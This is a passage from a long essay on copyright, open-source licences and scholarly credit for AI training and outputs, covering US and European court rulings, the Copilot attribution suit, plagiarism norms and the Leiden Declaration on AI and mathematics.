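Anthropic later agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, which ended the case before an appeals court could review the ruling on training. The appeal described in Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* is about lawyers' fees. The settlement covers roughly half a million books, at about $3,000 each. Nobody needed a membership test or an influence estimate to work out whom to pay, because Anthropic had taken the books from pirate libraries whose catalogues list them.

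Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after Alsup's ruling. He found Meta's use of thirteen authors' books highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on harm to the market for their books. The record contained no evidence of such harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). Chhabria thought the authors had neglected their best argument, that a model can flood the market with competing books. Alsup had dismissed that argument, but Chhabria expected it to defeat many AI companies on a fuller record. He also found that even experts could not get Llama, Meta's model, to produce more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. In June 2026 the authors asked him for permission to appeal, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026).

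On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first American appeals court to rule on training, in a case about a legal search engine. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) recounts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that a contractor for Ross, a start-up, wrote about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from court opinions graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The drafters took thousands of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw database. The court held that this was not fair use, because Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose highly similar to Thomson Reuters' own and aimed to compete directly with it.

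Commentators dispute how far the decision reaches. Ross's software only returned passages from existing opinions, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* says the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case. Before the argument, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, had listed two other differences: headnotes are not very creative, and Ross competed with Westlaw more directly than a chatbot competes with a novel. Ross lost even though the headnotes' low creativity should have helped it. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the rights holders' reading.

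Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court got merger wrong. Under merger, copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express the idea. This matters a good deal for code, since there are only a few ways to check, for example, whether a string begins with a four-digit year. If other courts also apply merger narrowly, programmers who write short routines will have more grounds to sue.

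Most open-source programmers would have difficulty showing market harm, because they give their code away and can't point to lost sales. When a model emits their routine without a notice, they lose credit, but the fourth fair-use factor concerns financial harm. Some companies sell commercial licences to customers who want to avoid the GPL's terms, and they could lose those customers to a model that writes an equivalent program. These companies would probably make better plaintiffs than the programmer who wrote the date routine.

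*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that, as of 5 November 2026, American courts had not settled whether AI firms may train on protected work. Two trial judges had accepted training on books, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that their rulings rested on records specific to those cases. The only appeals court to rule on training decided against the defendant. The next large test is the group of cases against OpenAI in New York, which *AI and Copyrights* (CCIA, 2026) calls the most important opportunity yet to resolve the question. CCIA is a technology trade association that argues training is fair use.

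### Does a model contain the works it can reproduce?

If the finished weights contain a copy of the date routine, everyone who distributes the model also distributes the routine, and a developer relying on fair use must justify that as well as the copying during training. In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite conclusions on whether a model's weights contain copies of its training material.

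GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs, largely word for word, in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts, only what they have learned from the training data as a whole, and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. The Munich Regional Court rejected both arguments. It held that the lyrics were fixed in the weights, since prompts could bring them out again and they were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It also held that the author's right over copies "in any form" covers copies stored as probabilities. German law lets companies copy works to analyse them for patterns, but the court held that this exception does not extend to a model that retains the works. The judgment was open to appeal.

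A week earlier, the English High Court had decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, which licenses photographs, had dropped its claim about the model's training because it could not show that any of it took place in Britain. Its remaining copyright claim was that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country, the model itself. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing such as a set of weights could be an infringing copy, but she held that Stable Diffusion was not one because it has never stored Getty's pictures. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

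The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested, because the evidence differed. In Munich the model reproduced the works nearly intact, while in London the judge accepted that the weights held no pictures. The sizes of Olmo 3's weights and training data show that a model can't hold everything it was trained on, yet researchers have extracted many thousands of passages from much smaller models. A court can therefore sensibly ask only whether a model contains a copy of a particular work. For a routine that a model reproduces from its first line, the Munich reasoning fits better. American law supports this reasoning, since it defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it "with the aid of a machine".

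Finding that a model can reproduce even one work has practical effects when anyone can download the weights. In Adafruit's tests, Qwen2.5 could reproduce about half of a short script word for word. On the Munich court's view, a website that hosts that model may be distributing part of the script. The script's licence would then require a notice to go with it, but nobody distributes models with such notices.

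Finding a copy inside a model doesn't show whether the copy is lawful. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup assumed that Claude retained compressed copies of the plaintiffs' books but still held that the training was fair use, because no infringing text had reached users.

### The lawsuit over Copilot

In November 2022, anonymous programmers who had published code on GitHub under open-source licences sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI. They alleged that Copilot, trained on all public GitHub repositories, sometimes emitted their code without the name, copyright notice and licence terms that the licences require. Of the cases on this subject, theirs most directly concerns whether an output must carry the author's notice.

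They did not sue for copyright infringement, which would have led straight to a fight over fair use. An American author also has to register a work with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement, and few programmers register anything. The programmers relied instead on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protects copyright management information: the author's name, the copyright notice, the licence terms and similar details attached to a work. Troutman (2025) counts eight such categories in the statute. The section forbids anyone without authority to

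- intentionally remove or alter this information, or
- distribute copies of a work knowing that someone has removed or altered it.

In both cases the person must also know, or have reason to know, that the act will cause, help or hide an infringement. Damages for each violation range from $2,500 to $25,000, whatever the author actually lost. In their complaint, the plaintiffs calculated a minimum of $9 billion by assuming that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received one offending output and that each output involved three violations (1.2 million × 3 × $2,500). Many outside groups filed briefs because the potential damages were so large.

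In May 2023, Judge Jon Tigar of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed most of the other claims, including those for fraud and interference with contracts (Knowing Machines, *Doe 1 v. GitHub*). The programmers then added examples of Copilot reproducing their own code. In June 2024 he dismissed the section 1202(b) claim too, on the ground of identicality, the requirement that the work without the notice be identical to the original (Sinatra, 2024, *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*). The programmers had cited research on memorisation, but Tigar noted that, according to the same research, Copilot rarely emitted memorised code in ordinary use. He then let them appeal the question immediately to the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states.

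That court ruled on 16 September 2026 in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*. Judge Miller (2026) first dealt with standing, the rule that federal courts hear only people who have suffered an injury or face a real risk of one. The defendants argued that the possible release of similar code was too speculative. The court disagreed and found that the programmers had plausibly alleged a substantial risk. That part of the ruling helps other authors, who can sue without waiting until they find that a model has output their code to someone else.

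The programmers still lost, on an argument that runs in four steps:

1. Section 1202(b) concerns removing or altering a notice, or distributing copies after someone has done so.
2. A person can remove a notice only from something that carried it, that is, from a copy of the existing work.
3. By the programmers' own account, Copilot finds statistical patterns in code and writes the likeliest completion, so what it produces is a new work.
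4. The new work never carried the notice, so Copilot has removed nothing.

The second step matters most. Without it, section 1202(b) would require people to name the author of anything their own work resembles, even if copyright allowed the imitation or they had created their work independently. EFF and Public Knowledge (2025), two groups that campaign for users' rights online, told the court that Congress had created no such duty. Authors Alliance (2025) argued that the section applies to exact copies or large excerpts and not to new adaptations, because nothing has been removed from them. The step also fits the ordinary meaning of "remove".

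The programmers gave a fair but incomplete answer, that nothing in the section's text, context or purpose requires an identical copy. GitHub and Microsoft replied that identicality was a straw man and that the real issue was whether anyone had removed anything. On that reasoning, someone could avoid liability by retyping the date routine without its header, because the new file never carried the notice. Yet few people would say that the typist had left the author's name alone. The court seems to have recognised this problem. According to CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), the judges held that merely alleging that a similar or derivative work lacks the notice is insufficient, but accepted that similarity can be circumstantial evidence of removal. A jury could infer that the typist started from the original and left the header out. With Copilot, it is hard to say when the notice was left out.

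The third step is weak for memorised code. The complaint included examples in which Copilot's output was "essentially verbatim", and a memorised passage reproduced in the output is a copy rather than a new work. If the Munich court is right that a model can contain a text, Copilot may sometimes copy from a stored original. But the programmers would still have to show that the stored passage included the notice. A header sits at the top of a file, and the routine may start 200 lines further down. A model that reproduces only the routine leaves out the header, much as a person who photocopies one page of a book leaves out the rest. Whether leaving out the header counts as removing it is the same question disputed in the second step, so the programmers gain little by defeating the third.

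Bersh (2026), in a note in the *Stanford Law Review*, proposes a middle course in which a company would be liable only for outputs that exactly match its training data. In those cases the loss of the notice is clear, and the company could have prevented it with a filter like the one GitHub already runs. The rule would be easy to apply, but changing a single variable name would end the liability. The programmers alleged that Copilot's output is more often a modified copy than a verbatim one, so the rule would not cover most of what they complained about.

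The court did not decide whether the companies had removed notices while preparing the training data. The programmers raised this "input" theory too late, so the judges treated it as forfeited, meaning that they couldn't use it on appeal because they hadn't properly put it to the lower court. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that they had not given the court sufficient notice of it. This was probably their better argument, because software that cleans training data does delete things from existing copies, as the Olmo team's clean-up probably did with standard licence texts.

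Other plaintiffs have tried the input theory, with mixed results. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* accused Meta of stripping copyright notices from their books before training. Chhabria rejected the claim two days after his fair use ruling, reasoning that if the training was lawful, there was no infringement for the missing notices to hide. If other judges follow him, the theory can't succeed where training is fair use. In August 2026 another Californian judge dismissed a similar suit by an artist, who may try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*. But in New York, where Ninth Circuit rulings aren't binding, Judge Sidney Stein ruled in December 2025 that publishers can bring claims against OpenAI for intentionally removing copyright information, as Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* reports.

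People on both sides have overstated the decision. CCIA, which had filed a brief for the defendants, announced that the court had saved AI training, though the judges ruled on neither training nor fair use. In the same article, CCIA concedes that AI-generated code can still lead to liability. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, calls the ruling a win for programmers. That is true for programmers who use Copilot, but less obviously so for those whose code was used to train it.

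### What the licences demand

Two claims for breach of contract survive, one that the companies broke the terms of the open-source licences and one that they sold the licensed code. These claims suit the programmers' grievance better than section 1202(b) does, because a licence is a promise about notices. Whether the companies ever accepted the licences' conditions is a hard preliminary question. If training is fair use, GitHub and OpenAI will argue that they didn't need the permission and so never accepted the conditions. GitHub can add that every user agrees to terms of service that let it copy and analyse their code to run its service. Under the same terms, users do not give GitHub the right to sell their content, which is presumably why the programmers pleaded a sale.

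Breaking the credit terms of an open-source licence can also infringe copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a case about model-train software, an American appeals court held that the licence's credit terms were conditions of the permission to copy. Someone who ignores such conditions is copying without permission, so the author can ask for an injunction and isn't limited to contract damages, which may be close to nothing for free code.

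If the thirty lines are a copy of the author's routine and the programmer ships them in a product, what the programmer owes depends on the licence.

| Licence | What triggers the duty | What the programmer must do |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Distributing the code or a "substantial portion" of it | Include the copyright line and the licence text |
| Apache 2.0 | Distributing the code or a work derived from it | Include the licence, keep existing notices, mark changed files, pass on any NOTICE file |
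| GPL version 3 | Distributing a program based on the code | Offer the whole program's source code under the GPL |
| AGPL version 3 | The same, or letting people use a modified version over a network | The same, and offer the source to those users |

The MIT licence requires its copyright and permission notice to be included only in copies or "substantial portions" of the software. Thirty lines from a sixty-line repository are plainly a substantial portion, but the two lines that handle two-digit years, taken from a large library, may not be.

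A few lines of copyleft code do not automatically turn a whole product into free software, though programmers often fear they will. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *17.15 Copyright Interests—Derivative Work* defines a derivative work as one that recasts, transforms or adapts an existing work, and it limits the first author's control to the elements taken from that work. The rest of the product still belongs to the programmer. Shipping the product without meeting the GPL's terms infringes the copyright in the copied lines, and the programmer can end the infringement by publishing the source or rewriting those lines. Version 3 of the GPL restores a first-time violator's permission if they fix the problem within 30 days of being notified.

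All of this assumes that the programmer knows where the lines came from. Copyright infringement doesn't require knowledge or intent, so a programmer who received the routine from a model in good faith can still infringe. The programmer has the duty to include the notice but is the person least able to find it. Some vendors promise to cover business customers' legal costs, as Microsoft does for Copilot's commercial customers who keep its safety features on. This compensates the programmer but doesn't give the author credit.

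Some authors have responded with licences that forbid training. The Non-AI Licenses project publishes versions of MIT and other common licences with an added ban on using the code in training data. These are no longer open-source licences in the usual sense, because the Open Source Initiative's definition rules out restrictions on how people may use the software. As described above, where training is fair use, the developer doesn't need the licence's permission and so doesn't have to meet its conditions, including the ban.

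Terms against training have more force in the European Union than in America. The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows companies to copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved that right. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable. In America, Stein held in the same December ruling that ignoring robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers should not copy from a website, does not break the law against bypassing technical locks. Neither system helps the author of a forked repository very much, because whoever made the fork may have left the refusal out.

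### The right to be named

Continental European law treats being named as a right separate from the right to be paid. Section 13 of the German copyright act gives authors the right to be recognised as authors and to decide whether the work carries their name. In France this right is perpetual, and an author can't sell it. An author there could complain of a missing name even after selling every economic right in the work, or after a court had found that the copying itself fell under an exception.

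English-speaking countries give programmers much weaker rights to credit. British law gives authors a right to be named but excludes computer programs from it. The American equivalent covers only certain works of visual art. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the US Supreme Court ruled that trademark law doesn't provide this right either, so a company can repackage a work whose copyright has expired without saying who made it. Most authors in the United States therefore have a legal claim to credit only through a licence, and the strength of that claim depends on the licence.

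Even the European right to be credited covers a work's expression, not its ideas. Under Section 13 of the German Copyright Act, Andreas Thom, who works in Dresden, could object if someone published pages of his 2019 paper without his name, but not if a model used the paper's main idea in a differently worded proof. Credit for ideas is a matter of scholarly custom nearly everywhere.

In the Munich case, ChatGPT had sometimes produced altered lyrics and presented them as the songwriters' own. GEMA argued that this false credit violated the songwriters' personal rights, but the court dismissed that part of the claim. Requiring a name on every output could still wrong authors if the model guessed the names.

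### Who has to prove where an output came from

An author who sues has to prove the case, which in most civil disputes means showing that it is more likely true than not. A defendant who claims fair use has to prove it. What the author has to prove and who holds the evidence both depend on the claim.

| Complaint | What the author must establish | Who holds the main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training copied my work | The developer copied it | The developer |
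| The output copies my work | Copying, and that the output took protected expression | The author, for similarity; the developer, for access |
| Someone removed my notice | Removal from an existing copy, with the required knowledge | The developer |
| The company broke my licence | Acceptance of the licence, and the breach | Both |

Copyright law favours authors more than the retraining test does, in two respects. First, copying from a copy is still infringement, so an author whose routine reached the model through forty forks needn't show which file the model learned it from. The forks that hide the repository's influence in a retraining test strengthen the legal case, because each is another route by which the author's code could have reached the model. Second, being able to write the same code unaided is no defence to copying it, so showing that a retrained model still produces the routine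 would not excuse copying by the original one.

Judges can establish provenance without any such experiment, as the trial judge did in *Ross*. The headnotes and the training questions described the same court opinions, so some resemblance was inevitable. Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording was close to the questions. The judge compared each question with the headnote and with the opinion behind it. For 2,243 of them, or 79%, he found the question so like the headnote and so unlike the opinion that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. Someone could test the date routine the same way, by comparing the model's output with the author's code and with the published standard for dates. Anything the output shares with the code but not with the standard, such as the cutoff of 43, needs an explanation other than the standard.

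Statistical tests would add little in court. The basic version of Banaei and colleagues' membership test flagged training documents 3.8 times as often as others. If an author's other evidence showed a 50% chance that their work was used in training, a positive result would raise it to 79%. An author with little other evidence would still fall short of the "more likely than not" standard.

The developer has better evidence. Plaintiffs can demand its training records once a case gets past the first motions, but they depend on the company to search them properly. In September 2026, according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, Meta told a California court which magazines it had used for training and listed nine issues from a 17-year period. The judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me". An author who hasn't sued can't demand these records, and a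 programmer with one short routine will seldom find a lawsuit worth its cost.

Some legislators want to shift the burden of proof to AI companies instead. In December 2025 a group of French senators introduced a bill under which courts would presume that an AI company had used a work if there was some indication that it had, unless the company proved otherwise. A developer with good records could easily rebut the presumption, but one that had discarded its records would lose some cases in which it had not used the work. The senators would probably see that as an incentive to keep records.

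## Is it wrong to learn from others' work without giving credit?

Using someone's idea without naming them is usually lawful, but most scholars would call it plagiarism. Conversely, a company that puts the date routine into a closed product and prints the author's name on every copy may be breaking a copyleft licence, but it hasn't plagiarised anyone. In *Plagiarism is Not a Crime*, Brian Frye, a law professor at the University of Kentucky, distinguishes copyright, which forbids certain uses without permission, from plagiarism norms, which forbid copying expressions, facts and ideas without naming their source. A court ruling in a developer's favour therefore doesn't settle whether the developer has treated an author badly.

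### Plagiarism and intent

The US rules on research misconduct, in *42 C.F.R. § 93.227*, define plagiarism as taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words "without giving appropriate credit". Copying sentences or paragraphs almost word for word counts if it materially misleads readers about what the author contributed. Reusing stock phrases describing a common method doesn't count, and neither do credit disputes between former collaborators. By this standard, publishing thirty lines of code that repeat someone's misspelt comment, without credit, would probably be plagiarism, but publishing the usual check of a date's format would not.

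The definition leaves out what the plagiarist knew. Intent matters later, when an institution decides whether someone committed misconduct. A finding of misconduct requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS ORI Final Rule on Research Misconduct* explains that the current rule is the first to define these words. Acting recklessly means doing or reporting research with "indifference to a known risk" of plagiarism, fabrication or falsification. The US Office of Research Integrity (2025) tied "recklessly" to those risks after commenters asked for a clearer definition. Institutions must follow the rule for allegations they receive from 1 January 2026.

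Someone can therefore plagiarise without committing misconduct. But researchers now widely know that a language model may reproduce an idea without naming its author, so a researcher who publishes a model's proof without searching the literature comes close to indifference, unlike one who searches properly but misses an obscure paper. The rule applies to institutions that take money from the US Public Health Service, so it normally wouldn't cover a company's privately funded mathematics.

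People also plagiarise without realising it. In cryptomnesia, someone reproduces an idea they once came across and takes it for their own. A court found that George Harrison had done this with a tune. Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Provenance Problem*, see two wrongs in such a case, even though it is unintentional. One person gets credit they haven't earned, and another loses credit they deserve.

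Their example for language models is a scholar who accepts a chatbot's paragraph that closely follows an obscure 1975 paper by someone called Smith. The scholar has never read Smith's paper, so this isn't a case of forgetting a source. The same thing can happen between people, when a senior colleague who read Smith decades ago passes on Smith's idea in conversation. But chatbots could make such cases far more common, and the scholar could share the blame with a colleague but not with a model.

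Smith may have lost less than the example suggests. A paper that a model saw once probably had little effect on any one answer, and Earp and colleagues accept that the match could be a coincidence. They see a stronger case for crediting a paper that is well known in a small field, since it probably did shape the output. Even if the match was a coincidence, Smith published the idea first, and the scholar should say so in print once somebody points it out.

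In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians comment on OpenAI's result. One of them, Melanie Matchett Wood, notes that when a human author leaves out related work, colleagues assume the author didn't know about it. She thinks it is hard to make the same assumption about ChatGPT, which is "in some sense" familiar with all the earlier work. This description is generous, since a model may retain almost nothing of a paper it was trained on. Still, people who publish a model's proof can't assume that its ideas are independent of the literature.

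### The comparison with human learning

The best-known defence of training without credit is that people learn from others all the time without naming them. Two judges disagreed about a version of it in June 2025. In *Bartz*, the authors argued that training Claude on their books was like using the books to teach a person to write, and that they could forbid it. Judge Alsup replied in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025) that everyone reads texts and then writes new ones, and that making people pay each time they remember a book or draw on it would be "unthinkable". The authors also feared that training would lead to a flood of competing works. Alsup thought this was no different from complaining that "training schoolchildren to write well" would do the same.

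Judge Chhabria called the comparison to teaching children "inapt" two days later, in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) in the case against Meta. He reasoned that teaching children doesn't create a product that lets one person produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, welcomed the remark. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025) replied that, on the evidence so far, AI tends to help people research, learn and create more than it replaces them.

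The judges were discussing payment and lost sales. Applied to credit, the argument becomes:

1. People may learn from others' work without naming everyone they learned from.
2. Training a model resembles human learning in the respects that make this acceptable.
3. So a developer may train a model without naming everyone whose work it used.

The premise about people holds for learning but not for publishing. A mathematician needn't list the teachers and textbooks behind a proof, but must cite the paper that contains its main step. Alsup may be right that paying for a book every time one draws on it is unthinkable, but scholars routinely cite their sources every time. So even if the argument succeeds, it justifies only the training, and doesn't excuse a developer who publishes a model's output containing someone's specific idea without credit.

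Training also differs from human learning in two ways that matter for credit. A person often remembers where a recent and specific idea came from, or at least that it came from somewhere, but training a model keeps no record of where ideas came from. A popular model can also leave out the same name for everyone who asks, while a forgetful teacher misleads only one class. Chhabria's point about scale concerned sales, but it also applies to credit. Neither difference makes training wrong in itself, but both are reasons to check a model's output for borrowed ideas more thoroughly than a colleague's.

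### The terms of sharing

Scientists and open-source programmers give away work that they could have kept to themselves. Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, who calls mathematics one of the few successful examples of a "gift economy". But Frye (2020) writes in *Plagiarize This Paper* that academics expect credit in return. Frye calls credit "the coin of the scholarly realm" and says academics regard anyone who copies without giving it as a thief.

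On this view, authors share their work on the understanding that anyone who uses it will name them. A developer who trains a model on the work is using it, so the developer breaks that understanding when the model passes the work on without the author's name.

Open-source programmers set out their terms for credit in their licences, which cover code but not methods. If a model's answer contains only a programmer's method, the model's developer hasn't broken a promise to that programmer.

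The scholarly understanding does cover ideas, but not common knowledge. Martin (2026) points out in *Automated plagiarism* that someone writing about evolution needn't cite Darwin or Wallace, because readers already know whose idea it was, but a specific idea needs a citation. A mathematician can therefore complain if a published AI proof uses a lemma without credit, but not if it uses a standard technique such as completing the square.

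It is less clear whether the authors' understanding extended to machines. Victor Wang, another of the nine mathematicians who commented on the unit-distance result, raised this about Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Judging by its chain of thought, the model probably used their papers on number fields. Wang asks whether the three expected that an AI might derive headline results from their work, possibly with large sums of money at stake. Wang also asks whether mathematicians who post papers on arXiv want them to be free for AI as well, and says the "implicit social contract" between mathematicians and AI companies deserves more attention. Harris wrote in Silicon Reckoner's *About that Erdős problem* that Wang came closer than the other eight to addressing the political issue.

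Because the contract is implicit, each side can decide for itself whether it allows training. The authors never agreed to training, but most never excluded it either. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a statement by a working group of 16 researchers, complains that companies exploit licences and access arrangements written without AI in mind.

One fair way to decide what credit is owed is to ask what authors expected of their human readers when they published. They expected a citation for a specific result, but not a share of the reader's income or a veto over who could study the paper. They might have asked for more if they had foreseen commercial use on this scale, but nobody can say how much.

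Frye rejects the duty to give credit. In *Aspirational Attribution* (2026), he describes knowledge as a commons and the rules against plagiarism as fences that scholars put up to claim parts of it. He would have authors give credit only when they find it helpful or deserved. That suits an author who wants nothing in return, such as a programmer who chooses the 0BSD licence, which doesn't require attribution. But it is a poor answer to someone who made an attribution notice a condition of using their work.

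### What authors and readers lose

An author whose idea circulates without credit can lose priority, the recognition for being first, and with it a better chance of a job, promotion or funding. Readers can also miss later corrections. In Earp and colleagues' example, García found an error in Smith's paper in 1978 and Müller repaired the idea in 1981. Someone who gets Smith's idea from a chatbot without her name has no lead to García's or Müller's work and may repeat the error.

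In *After Math*, philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue that mathematicians want proofs they can understand and connect with existing knowledge, and that a computer check provides neither the understanding nor the connection. Citations are one of the most straightforward ways to make that connection.

In *AI Didn't Steal the Mathematician's Work, Sam Altman Did*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) compares OpenAI's alleged conduct over the Navier–Stokes proof to attending a colleague's seminar, making a few additions to the work and claiming it as one's own. A decent attendee would have told the speaker about the missing steps. The speaker would then have finished the paper and thanked the attendee or, for a large enough contribution, added them as an author. If companies ignore such customs, Baker expects science as a whole to suffer, because researchers will keep their work secret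 until it is finished or share it with only a few people they trust.

The comparison depends on the allegation being true, which Baker says he can't assess. The attendee heard the talk, whereas OpenAI denies having seen Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts and admits only to having heard a rumour, which is more like hearing in the corridor that a talk went well. Baker's prediction could hold even if the allegation is false, because researchers who merely suspect that their drafts could help a competitor have a reason to stop sharing them.

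Better credit would repair only part of this harm. Baker accepts that a proper citation would probably have removed any charge of plagiarism, but OpenAI would still have finished first. Researchers have always run the risk that someone else will prove a theorem before them, and being cited doesn't undo that loss.

Frye doubts that credit does much to encourage research. He is replying to two Stanford law professors, Lemley and Ouellette (2025), who argue in *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI* that users of AI should identify where its ideas come from. Frye says they believe credit gives scholars a reason to produce more, but he finds no evidence for this. He argues that most scholarship is never cited, and that legal scholars write anyway because they want jobs, tenure and research money. He admits that he has no evidence for the opposite view either.

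His list of other motives supports his argument less than he thinks, because a tenure committee rewards people for work that it believes is theirs. If a company announces a researcher's result as its own discovery, the committee may believe the company. His doubts are more reasonable when an otherwise honest paper leaves out a single citation, because that seldom changes anyone's career.

Frye also objects that plagiarism norms favour established scholars over newcomers. But if writers no longer had to search for sources and relied on the names a model produces, established scholars would probably be favoured even more. A model is most likely to name the right author when its training data often mentioned that author alongside the idea, which is more common for famous people. The Leiden Declaration says that AI's threats to mathematics often fall hardest on students and early-career researchers.

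### Credit that nobody can trace

Developers can also argue that credit is impossible:

1. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible.
2. Tracing a model's output back to its sources is usually impossible.
3. So nobody has a duty to name those sources.

Critics reply that developers who chose an untraceable method can't use that as an excuse for not giving credit, just as a shop that throws away its invoices still owes its suppliers. This reply is strong when developers could have kept the information, as when they delete authors' notices from the training data or don't log which pages their agents opened. It is weaker for training itself, because nobody has shown how to train a leading model while tracking what each document contributed to each answer. The developers' only alternative was not to build the model, and some critics would say they should have done that. A more modest conclusion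 is that developers still owe whatever credit they can give.

It is possible to give a good deal of credit without tracing anything through a model, because a literature search can show who published an idea first. OpenAI didn't credit Stephen Miller's 2016 paper, although it was the top result of an ordinary web search. The impossibility of tracing a model's sources therefore excuses an omission only if a competent literature search would have missed the earlier work.

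Frye calls searching for the sources of a model's output unworkable, because users would have to look up every phrase, and he says readers could do that themselves. But one author can search once for every reader. Frye also argues that since models reproduce conventional wisdom, it makes sense to assume that their ideas belong to nobody. That may be true of a chatbot's essay on time management, but it doesn't fit a proof that used specialist ideas from number theory to settle an 80-year-old question. He is more convincing when he notes that scholars tend to see their own ideas everywhere, so an author can't be expected to satisfy everyone who claims to be owed credit.

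Disclosing the use of AI doesn't solve the problem either. Earp and colleagues consider an author who publishes every prompt and edit. This would deal with the first wrong, the author's undeserved credit, but Smith would still get no credit. It would also be impractical, since a day's work can involve hundreds of prompts, some of them private. The Leiden Declaration has a more useful rule for the remaining cases. Authors who can't establish where an idea came from should say so in the paper, which takes one sentence and tells readers that it's still unsettled who deserves credit.

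### Who owes the credit?

A model can't owe credit in any useful sense. Lance Fortnow's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) quotes the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose position, which most publishers follow, is that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. Martin still finds it useful to call a model a plagiarist, comparing it to a speechwriter who steals from someone else's speech for a politician to deliver. The comparison describes the chain of copying well, but a politician can fire a speechwriter, while a model has no reputation or job to lose. Baker holds the company responsible, and compares blaming the AI to a violent drunk blaming the whiskey.

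OpenAI's unit-distance paper lists only the company as its author. Fortnow, a computer scientist, compares this to the ATLAS Collaboration's paper on the Higgs boson, which lists nearly three thousand people at the end. He thinks that if OpenAI published its paper formally, it should list everyone who worked on the model. He would leave out the mathematicians whose papers were in the training data, because authors cite the work they rely on and don't make its writers co-authors. Fortnow thought OpenAI's paper had a healthy list of references, but Wood thought it failed to credit closely related ideas properly.

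Fortnow regards a model as a tool once a company releases it. Someone who uses it to prove a theorem, even with a single prompt, should disclose its role but needn't name the developer as an author. That person then takes on the duty to cite earlier work, but it would be unfair to leave this entirely to them, because they can't see the training data and may not see which pages the model opened.

| Who | What they can check | What they owe |
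|---|---|---|
| The model | The literature, if it has search tools | Nothing, because it can't take responsibility |
| A company that publishes its own model's result | Training records, logs of the run, the literature | Full citations, like any other author |
| A company that only supplies the model | Training records and logs | The information that users need to find sources |
| A user who publishes the output | The literature, and whatever logs the product shows | Citations after a proper search, and a statement of any gaps |

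How much searching is enough depends on what the user is publishing. For the thirty-line date routine, it seems reasonable to run the code once through a tool that finds matching public code. Nobody would expect that for a two-line fix. A team announcing a solution to a famous problem, however, should ask specialists what is already known.

Earp and colleagues worry about a responsibility gap, in which an author like Smith suffers a loss and nobody is fully to blame for it. But people can have a duty to put something right without being to blame. Someone who receives a neighbour's parcel by mistake has done nothing wrong but still has to hand it over. Similarly, a user who learns of Smith's paper after publishing owes her a correction.

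### The Leiden Declaration

The Leiden Declaration, dated 2 June 2026, is mathematicians' most organised attempt so far to write such duties down. It grew out of a September 2025 conference of about 60 people at Leiden University's Lorentz Center, after which the working group spent eight months on the text. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it. According to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*, the declaration had just over 130 signatories when it came out, and the number later passed 2,600. The union's secretary general, Christoph Sorger, wrote that he didn't expect every colleague to agree with every sentence.

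The Declaration holds human authors solely responsible for complete and accurate citations, whatever tools they used. Because AI tools are known to be bad at naming sources, it asks authors to actively look for the work that made a result possible. Leiden University (2026) introduced the text by asking how anyone can tell a new AI proof from a clever reworking of existing ones. An advantage of asking authors to search is that they can do it without answering that question.

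The Declaration also says that nobody should use mathematicians' material as training data without consent, and then that publishing agreements should let authors opt out. The second standard is weaker, because papers can be used unless their authors object. Either standard requires more than the credit owed under the scholarly bargain. An author who wants only a citation has no reason to forbid training, and a ban on training would give no credit to anyone whose ideas reached the model through other people's papers.

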